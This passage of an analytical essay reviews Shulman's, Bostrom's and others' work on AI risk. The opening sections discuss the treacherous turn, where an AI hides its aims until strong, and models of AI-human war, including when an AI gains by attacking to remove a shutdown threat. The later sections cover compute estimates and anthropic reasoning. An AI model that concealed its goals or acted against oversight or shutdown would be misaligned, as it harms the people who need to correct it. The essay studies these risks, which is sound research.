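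### Bostrom's convergence thesis and the treacherous turn

Bostrom credited Omohundro with two "pioneering papers" on the drives and stated the idea more carefully in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull, which people don't feel toward filling in a tax return even though doing so is useful for many of their purposes.

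Bostrom was mainly concerned with a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition, for which p is close to 1. Shulman asked about intermediate values of p. The two arguments are compatible, since an AI that is certain to win should attack whenever W exceeds C, however small the difference. Bostrom also noted that agents competing with others of similar power may not find more resources worth pursuing, and that strategic considerations could qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understood. Shulman's comparison is one way to start working out those qualifications.

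Near the end of the paper Bostrom came close to making the comparison himself. He imagined an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi and helps people because this is the best way to do so. If destroying humanity would yield more decimals than further cooperation, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He did not cite Shulman here, or Fox and Shulman for his other main thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, although their title denies one link between intelligence and goals. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because Yudkowsky had been making similar points for years and Bostrom quoted him at length on a related one.

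The sinister turn became the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and that name lasted. An unfriendly AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The 2012 version requires only a change in the AI's circumstances, whereas in Bostrom's version the AI expects the change and conceals its aims until then, much as Shulman and his co-authors had described in 2010 and 2011.

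### Recent work on war, trade and legal rights

Shulman's comparison leaves out how people will respond if they can work out the AI's calculation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes their response. In its model, cooperation can be stable only if the AI expects to be worse off for attempting a takeover. Otherwise, a rational policymaker will foresee the attempt and try to shut the AI down first.

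The model also suggests that a modest risk of shutdown gives a patient AI a strong incentive to remove the threat. Its example is a risk of 1 per cent per time step for an AI that values each step 1 per cent less than the one before. On a rough calculation, if the AI gets one unit of value per step, its future is worth 100 units without the threat and about 50 with it. Suppose an attack would either end the threat for good or end the AI, and winning would bring the AI nothing but safety. The attack is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 50 per cent. For a less patient AI facing the same risk, which values each step 10 per cent less than the last, the figure is about 92 per cent.

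Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein looked for a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. According to *From Conflict to Coexistence*, they argue that people and AIs are by default in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side expects the other to attack and therefore attacks first. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks, 4 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 0 from being attacked while peaceful, and 1 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1.

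Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs could gain from trade. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 in this example, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace can last. But peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too, getting 1 instead of 0.

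In Shulman's terms, the proposal raises C and makes the promise more believable, because an AI with legal rights could hold people to a contract. The proposal would work best while courts were stronger than the AI. It would also let AIs accumulate property, which they could use to win a later conflict.

Some writers expect AIs to do better through peace than conflict, even without new laws. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that an AI would have an enormous range of mutually beneficial arrangements to explore before hostility became its most rational option. Some of these would resemble domestication, with the AI in effect farming people for what they could provide, which need not be a catastrophe. But farmers keep only as many animals as they have a use for, and an AI might do the same with people. The paper is in effect claiming that C is high, which is most plausible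 while AIs depend on people to run power stations and build chips.

Goldstein applied the theory of war more directly in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which, according to The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. He started from the bargaining model that political scientists use to explain why states fight even though war destroys things both sides want. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. By fighting, the AI can expect 24 per cent of the original total and humanity 56 per cent. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the AI between 24 and 44 per cent.

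Wars happen when the two sides can't find or keep such a bargain. Goldstein argued that both failures are especially likely between people and AIs. The sides may disagree about who would win, because people can't easily measure an AI's capabilities or interpret its workings, and the two analyse information differently. A shift in power can also make promises worthless. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year, it will then reject any share below 64 per cent, whatever it agreed to earlier. Humanity could keep at most 36 per cent by waiting but can expect 56 per cent by fighting now, so it has a reason to attack first even if both sides know all the numbers and would prefer a lasting deal.

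This is the most serious objection to Shulman's second remedy, because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger. A promise by people to share the gains doesn't answer it, because the side whose power is growing has to make the binding commitment. An AI that is gaining power can do that only through something like the verifiable change of goals that Bostrom had in mind, or by handing over some lasting control while it is still weak.

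The abstract of Goldstein's paper describes it as "the first careful analysis" of whether AI and humanity will go to war. More than a decade earlier, Shulman had asked when an AI would start such a conflict and how people could make starting one less worthwhile. AI safety specialists knew Shulman's paper and credited him with the idea of easily satisfied goals, but others could easily miss it because it was an unrefereed working paper.

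## Two papers on computing power: repeating evolution, and AI limited by software

In two papers, Shulman and his co-authors used computing power to examine how soon, and how suddenly, AI systems might become stronger than their makers. In one, he and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of human intelligence inside a machine. In the other, he and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if computers became fast enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it.

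### Counting neurons

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and some people take this as evidence that engineers will manage it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguished two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem can't be extremely hard, whatever method engineers use. In the second, engineers copy evolution's method by running a genetic algorithm, a program that creates many varied candidates, keeps those that do best on a test, varies them and repeats. The second version needs an estimate of the computing power involved, and that estimate assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

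Shulman and Bostrom left out most of the history of life. Engineers have electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy. Shulman and Bostrom could therefore exclude bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms, of which 4 to 6 × 10^30 are alive today. Only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, seemed relevant.

In a genetic algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes much more computing power than creating them. Measuring a simulated animal's intelligence probably requires simulating its brain as it develops, learns and makes decisions. The two authors therefore counted neurons instead of animals.

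There are about 10^19 insects in the world. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, the total would be 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover tiny crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans made up less than a ten-millionth of that total before farming, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

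The program has to fit a billion years into one year, so it must run 10^9 times faster than life. If c is the number of operations per second (FLOPS) needed to simulate one neuron at its natural speed, the whole project needs

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c.

The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| How the program simulates neurons | FLOPS per neuron (c) | FLOPS for the whole project |
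|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neurons (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times too low for the stated inputs, and the text doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the authors divided by a thousand twice for the model that needs the least computation, which would take 10^37 down to 10^31. They may instead have had an even less demanding model in mind, but it would have to do one operation per neuron every 17 minutes, which is hard to make sense of. Neither author seems to have published a correction.

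### A century of Moore's law

The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, provided about 10^16 FLOPS. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would add about 15 orders of magnitude, bringing a machine like the K computer to 10^31 FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of this would not close the gap. With their printed low end of 10^31, a century would almost exactly close it. Correcting the low end to 10^34 makes their conclusion more secure, because the gap is then 18 orders of magnitude and takes about 120 years to close. With 10^44, it takes almost 190 years. They added that more machines, specialised chips or a longer run could contribute only a few more orders of magnitude. Three more, added to a century of progress, would be just enough to close the gap at the bottom of the corrected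 range, but far too few at the top.

In a discussion at Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much computing power money could buy. He guessed that a successful project would be worth about $500 billion, which would pay for some 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or 10^20 FLOPS in all. He took the requirement to be between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOPS, which left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. He expected 35 years of hardware improvements to close about five of them. With the corrected figures, the gap he described is 14 to 24 orders of magnitude.

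### How much a better search could save

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence, because intelligence is only one of many things that help an animal to reproduce. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A great deal of selection acts on how parasites and immune systems adapt to each other, and selection also has to keep removing the same lethal mutations as they recur.

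Engineers could avoid much of this by selecting for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests, and by stepping in when the search got stuck. A member of the 2014 reading group pointed out that a program can also kill off most of its population and let candidates reproduce strictly according to their scores.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that such improvements could plausibly save many orders of magnitude, but found no basis for saying whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. The range is so wide because savings of this kind multiply. Suppose that only a thousandth of the selection on animals with brains favoured intelligence, that a test lasting a few seconds can replace a month-long life (a roughly millionfold saving), and that a well-run search needs a thousandth as many animals in each generation. If the three savings are independent, they come to 12 orders of magnitude,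 though nobody has measured any of them.

A reduction of five orders of magnitude would leave a requirement of 10^29 to 10^39 FLOPS, still far out of reach. Ten would leave 10^24 to 10^34. Twenty-five would leave 10^9 to 10^19, and the K computer could have handled most of that range in 2012. At the low end, a home computer could have evolved human-level intelligence in a year. Nobody had done this, so the most generous combinations seem unlikely, but the evidence is weak because nobody knew which tests to use either.

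The two authors concluded that repeating evolution directly was "severely out of reach" and that feasibility depended on how much computation could be saved. The calculation is more useful as an upper bound. In his slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman called evolution an upper bound on the difficulty of a problem. Human designers have theories and foresight, which is why they achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission and evolution did not. If foresight also speeds up the search for intelligence, the computation required should be well below what evolution used.

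### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in a draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020 by comparing the training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. One of these, the evolution anchor, assumes that training will take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved.

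Cotra based her calculation on nematodes, which are very small worms. Sempere (2022) quotes it at length in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. About 10^21 worms at 10,000 FLOPS each gives 10^25 FLOPS, and nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 operations (FLOP). In the quoted passage, Cotra takes her dates from an online database and her animal numbers from a blog post, and she does not mention Shulman and Bostrom. The similarity is therefore not good evidence that she got the method from them.

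The 2012 paper gives a speed sustained for a year, so comparing it with Cotra's total means multiplying by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7. The corrected bottom of the 2012 range, 10^34 FLOPS, then becomes 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is very close to this and about 300 times the printed bottom. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Cotra in effect assumed fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom did (a typical nematode has about 300) and more operations for each.

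Her forecast did not depend much on evolution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, lists the anchors and the weights she gave them:

| Anchor | What training resembles | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain up to the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
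| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that people deferred to on when transformative AI would arrive.

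Sempere objected that neurons respond to the world around them, so a program that repeats evolution has to simulate that world too. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which has to track the board as well as run its network. He did not know how detailed the world would have to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, while simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might need far more than any supercomputer can provide.

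Whether this changes the total depends on how many animals can share a simulated world. Running one Minecraft world for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own world, those worlds would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating the surroundings requires more computation than simulating the brains once the surroundings need more than 10,000 FLOPS per worm. Shulman and Bostrom had discussed the same problem in 2012. They accepted that simulating nature down to the smallest physical detail would be hopeless, but thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

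Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up after about 15 hours. They decided that the exercise defeated the purpose of the anchor, because it replaced what evolution did with a guess about what might be enough. That criticism applies equally to the reductions in the 2012 paper. The neuron count has some evidence behind it, but subtracting an unknown 5 to 25 orders of magnitude makes the answer depend mostly on the guess.

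### What trained AI systems show about the estimate

The K computer could have done about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog review of Cotra's forecast, puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. According to Epoch AI figures cited in the review, the computing used for leading models grows about 3.6 times a year. Four years of that growth after PaLM would bring the largest training runs to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

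Such a run is still about 14 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's evolution anchor. It is 15 short of the corrected bottom of the 2012 range and 25 short of the top. (The review itself gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own multiplication gives 10^41.)

AI systems have nevertheless become very capable. According to Astral Codex Ten, they can do most tasks that take a person seconds, and by 2026 they were gradually mastering tasks that take hours. Their developers trained them by gradient descent rather than by simulating evolution. Gradient descent calculates how to change each of a network's parameters to reduce its errors, whereas a genetic algorithm tries random changes and keeps the good ones.

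This progress is strong evidence that engineers can produce a great deal of intelligence with far less computing power than evolution used, as Shulman suggested in his slides. It does not show that the estimate for repeating evolution was wrong, because nobody has tried to do that, or that a better genetic algorithm would save 15 orders of magnitude of computing power. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which exists only because evolution had already produced people. A genetic algorithm that started from simple nervous systems would not have that writing to learn from.

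The century of Moore's law also proved a poor guide to how fast computing for AI would grow. It counts only cheaper hardware, while companies also spent far more money and found better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute, which combines the growth in computation with the gains from better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations, growth at that rate would cover the 18 orders of magnitude to Cotra's evolution anchor in about 17 or 18 years. That rate probably can't last that long, since even with the better algorithms, training would need several billion times as much computation as in 2020. And an algorithm that reduces the computation needed to train language models would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution.

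### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Suppose instead that fast hardware arrives easily and the hard part is knowing what to run on it. Several writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, had argued that once processing power to match a human brain was cheap, the software would follow within about two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up this argument. ("Singularity" here means the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.)

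The argument is weakest in its step from hardware to software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises the talk that Sandberg and Shulman had given on this step the day before. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suggested that progress depends on rare insights that must come one after another, and on experiments that take time. On this view, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

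If that is right, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will be far more computing power available than one human-level AI needs. Sandberg called this a hardware overhang. If hardware is instead the last obstacle, the first AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and they will have to wait for better machines to run many copies.

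For example, suppose one human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOPS to run, which is Cotra's figure for a human brain, and a project's computers reach that speed in year 0. If the software is ready by then, the project can run one AI. With hardware improving tenfold every 6.7 years, it can run ten after almost seven years, 100 after 13 and 1,000 after 20. If the software isn't ready until year 20, the project goes from having no AI to being able to run 1,000 copies as soon as the software is finished. It could instead run ten copies at a hundred times human speed, if the program can use the hardware that way.

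Both projects can run 1,000 AIs in year 20, but people have had two decades to get used to the first project's AIs, find their faults and write laws, and no time to do so for the second's. The first project's AIs might shorten the wait by helping to design better chips, though someone would still have to build the factories to make them.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, and pessimists a late and sudden one. He thought it was hard to argue consistently for a change that was both late and smooth. He considered a sudden change more dangerous because it would come after years of disappointment, when few people would be prepared, and would reward whoever moved first and cut back on safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to. Brain emulation might arrive earlier, while hardware was still scarce.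 But if neuroscience were the last obstacle, the same surplus of computers would be available to run the first emulations.

Salamon (2011) used the same reasoning in an abstract on how quickly AI design might advance after the first human-level systems. She wrote that if AI is limited by software, there may be enough hardware by then to run AIs much faster than human speed.

### A hardware limit that still leaves spare hardware

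Since 2010, hardware seems to have held AI back more than Shulman and Sandberg expected. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades earlier, but that these only became competitive with more computing power. By its count, the computing used in AI had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become about 44 times as efficient since 2012. The efficiency figure comes from image recognition, however, and Astral Codex Ten reports much faster progress on harder tasks.

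By the reasoning of 2010, this should be reassuring because a hardware limit makes change gradual, but that reasoning assumes that the computer that produces the first AI is just big enough to run it. Modern systems need far more computing to train than to run. A training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs machines that together run at about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOPS. If one copy of the finished AI needs 10^15 FLOPS, the same machines can run about 46,000 copies as soon as training ends. Even an AI that arrives early, at the limit of what anyone can afford, would therefore arrive with a large overhang.

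This is roughly where the argument stands today. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that shortly after AI systems can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They could improve network designs, training methods and data without waiting for new chips. Forethought calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion and warns that it could happen too fast for society to prepare.

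### Would thousands of copies get anywhere?

One difficulty with the 2010 argument is that software can only be the last obstacle for decades if extra researchers don't help much, in which case a thousand extra digital researchers shouldn't help much either. Running them faster would help more, since a fast mind gets through a series of insights sooner, but it wouldn't speed up experiments. If an advance takes six months of thought and six months of experiments, researchers who think a hundred times faster still need a little over six months, so the rate of progress less than doubles.

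The research may also get harder as it goes on. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who compares designing minds with computational chemistry. Chemists now have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but their simulations are still difficult because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, a molecule twice as large takes four times the work. If the difficulty of designing minds grows in the same way, Naam says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 70 per cent of 2.

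Naam's calculation leaves out time. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 takes four years to design an AI with an intelligence of 2, because the difficulty is 2 squared. The new AI works twice as fast but faces a difficulty of 4 squared, or 16, so it needs eight years to reach 4. The next doubling takes 16 years, so progress continues but keeps slowing. Naam's analogy shows how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen, but chemistry is weak evidence of how quickly AI research gets harder.

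David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He gives five reasons to think that the hypothesis assumes too much growth, including that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. He also examines Chalmers's and Bostrom's philosophical arguments and finds surprisingly little support for the hypothesis.

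These are good objections to the claim that growth will keep accelerating, but they have less force against the hardware overhang, which only requires that many copies of an AI can start work at about the same time. If ideas get harder to find, the copies may produce only a burst of progress that fades, but that could still give one country the long lead that Shulman and Armstrong worried about.

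Sandberg also listed possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself, including investment, experiments, the supply of hardware and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, reprints the list as a set of objections to refute. Removing one limit helps only until the next one takes effect, which is a difficulty for both sides. If programming takes 40 per cent of a laboratory's research time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make research about 1.7 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the time for the whole process, including experiments, by 90 per cent.

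### Evidence on acceleration

Cotra's forecast provides an indirect test of how much AI had sped up its own development by 2025. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year but which became about three times as efficient.

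Software was therefore improving much faster than expected, but people were still doing most of the work. According to Astral Codex Ten, self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. Davidson's version, which allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, moved the middle estimate for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put the measured growth rates into the same model, which moved the estimate to 2030. Unexpectedly fast progress by people thus changed the forecast slightly more than the assumption of self-improvement had.

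The measurements cover 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether AI has sped up the research since. Astral Codex Ten also cites the AI Futures team's guess that serious self-improvement would start once AIs could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. At the time, the best systems were approaching tasks that take one day. There may be no such threshold if AI's help with research simply increases with each new model.

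A better test would compare how quickly similar research projects finish with and without AI, using the same number of chips. Chips are likely to be the main constraint on a software intelligence explosion, because automated researchers need them both to run and to do experiments. If the project with 46,000 copies uses half its chips for experiments, it can run only 23,000 copies. Each copy would then have about 1/46 as much computing power for experiments as each of 1,000 human researchers sharing all the chips.

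## What human evolution can and cannot show about the difficulty of AI

If human-level intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets with life, a program that copies evolution would have to simulate about a billion planets to expect one success. Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper is mostly about whether the history of life can rule out odds that low.

### From blind evolution to clever engineers

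The argument they examined goes back at least to 1976, when Moravec wrote that the existence of several intelligent species should make engineers confident of matching them soon. He compared intelligence to flight, which evolved in birds, bats and insects long before people built aircraft. In 2010, Chalmers argued more briefly that since evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

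Shulman and Bostrom found two claims in Chalmers's if-then premise: that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, and that engineers can solve any problem that was not very hard for evolution. The second claim depends on how good engineers are and needs its own evidence. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution almost never solves.

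The paper mainly examines the claim that intelligence was fairly easy to evolve. It may be that small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains and most planets with life produce them, or that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain circumstances contain anyone to observe them.

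In the slides for his talk on the subject, Shulman compared intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. A civilisation can arise on a planet where no animal has sonar. If sonar exists on only 1 per cent of planets with civilisations, people had a 1 per cent chance of finding it on Earth, and if it exists on all of them, people were certain to find it. Finding it therefore multiplies the odds that sonar is common rather than rare by 100. But every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens, so finding it on Earth does not change the odds that intelligence is common.

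The objection needs a very big universe. If there were only 10^24 planets and the odds of a civilisation arising on each were one in 10^1000, there would almost certainly be no civilisations anywhere, and the existence of even one would be overwhelming evidence that the odds are better than that. Some cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, which would be big enough even at those odds. If the odds were one in 10^15, 10^24 planets would be plenty.

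Even then, the objection is disputed. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's challenge to the same reasoning about the origin of life. On the usual view, life on Earth has a probability of 1 however hard it is for life to start, since people are here to ask. Whitmire replies that one should use the probability that life on Earth had before it began, as scientists do when they test a theory against facts they already knew. Life on Earth would then be strong evidence that life starts easily. This reasoning would clearly be right for a planet picked in advance, such as Mars, but nobody picked Earth in advance, and it is hard to say what an observer learns from being on it.

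### Ten rooms or a thousand

Two rules for reasoning about such evidence give conflicting answers. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know all this but can't see anyone else, and you discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

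The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in one's reference class, meaning the group one counts oneself as a member of. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, your chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. The probability of heads is therefore

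(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as under SSA, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails are equally likely. The same result follows more quickly from the fact that ten people end up in your situation whichever way the coin lands.

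| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after finding a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA answer depends on the reference class. If you count only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in your class is in your situation whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA, which the paper always combines with SSA, removes this dependence. A wider class gets more weight because it contains more observers, but your situation is a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel.

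Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose multiplying the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person from everyone who exists. In the coin story, ten people could be you after either result, but the chance of picking you is 1/10 after heads and 1/1000 after tails. The answer is 100/101, as under SSA. Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question, though they leave the formal theory to a later paper.

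### Near-certainty under SIA

SIA makes the evolutionary argument look extremely strong. If intelligence is easy to evolve, observers like us arise on about 10^1000 times as many planets as they would if it were hard, so SIA multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10^1000. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, all the other evidence makes hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, yet someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy.

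Many people object that this settles a question about the natural world without biological evidence, since no fossil or experiment could plausibly outweigh a factor of 10^1000. Brewer and colleagues refer to the "Presumptuous Philosopher", who uses the same reasoning to strongly favor any theory with a highly populated universe. SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to an infinite number of observers like us must become certain of it. A reader of *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, thought that this only showed the danger of being careless with infinity. That reply may address infinite populations, but a factor of 10^1000 is finite and raises much the same problem.

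SIA has an advantage in collective betting, which Shulman mentioned as a reason to accept it. Suppose everyone in the coin story bets $1 at even odds before seeing a room number. If they all bet on tails, the group wins $1,000 when the coin lands tails and loses $10 when it lands heads.

Even under SIA, intelligence probably doesn't evolve as easily as it could. If it always appeared quickly, few civilisations would find that it took 4.5 billion years, as it did on Earth. The lack of visible aliens is harder to interpret, because it has several possible explanations. Hanson used the name Great Filter for whatever stops dead matter from turning into civilisations that spread across the galaxy. Intelligence might hardly ever evolve, or civilisations might destroy themselves or be unable to travel between stars. SIA favours the explanations in which many civilisations like ours exist but fail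 to spread. If these explanations start with a probability of 0.1 per cent but allow a million times as many civilisations like ours, they become about 1,000 times as likely as the alternative.

This would be bad for humanity's prospects. It would help the evolutionary argument but might also weaken it in one respect. Shulman and Bostrom credit Katja Grace with observing that advanced AI should make it easier to cross space. If something stops every civilisation from crossing it, AI that powerful may be impossible to build.

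They thought the simulation argument probably made this point irrelevant. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that, if simulated brains can be conscious, computer simulations of people like us could greatly outnumber the originals. Under SIA, a small initial probability that we are in such a simulation becomes a near-certainty, because so many simulated observers would share our experiences. Our empty sky might then be part of the simulation and give no direct evidence about how many civilisations really exist.

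The number of simulated people depends mostly on how much of the universe's matter and energy civilisations control. A few civilisations per galaxy could perhaps control nearly all of it, so additional ones would barely increase that number. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the universe goes unused. The same reasoning also directly supports the feasibility of advanced AI, which would make it easier to produce huge numbers of simulated people. All of this support depends on accepting SIA, and those who reject it have to look at the biological evidence instead.

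### Intelligent animals outside the human line

Under SSA, everything that human-level intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely that was. Because it did not have to evolve again in another branch of life, the selection effect has much less influence on evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

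The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, use tools and signal to each other visually. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test, and one review judged them comparable to non-human apes.

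Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution can get from a worm's nervous system to complex learning, memory and tool use without astonishing luck. This rules out many of the ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, so it should lower the probability that it was. But an octopus may have a kind of intelligence that could not be developed to a human level, just as chess programs beat the best players but nobody can turn them into a general intelligence by making them bigger.

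The animals may also have shared our luck. Neurons seem to have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Many lineages evolved eyes, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. The worm might likewise have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Several lineages could also have benefited from the same event. If large brains on land only became worthwhile after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, elephants and crows owe their intelligence to the same accident as people do. They would then be much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily, though the octopus would be less affected.

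No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last steps to it were hard. People have driven many species extinct, including every other hominid, and have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will find no other species as intelligent as themselves on their own planet, even where evolution could easily have produced several.

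In his slides, Shulman therefore left three explanations open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a flatworm. A hard step may separate people from animals like crows or monkeys. Or the flatworm's brain may already have had a rare design that could keep growing, and selection effects hide how rare it was. The last possibility matters most for AI, because engineers might have to find that design without knowing what it is.

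### Why people arrived so late

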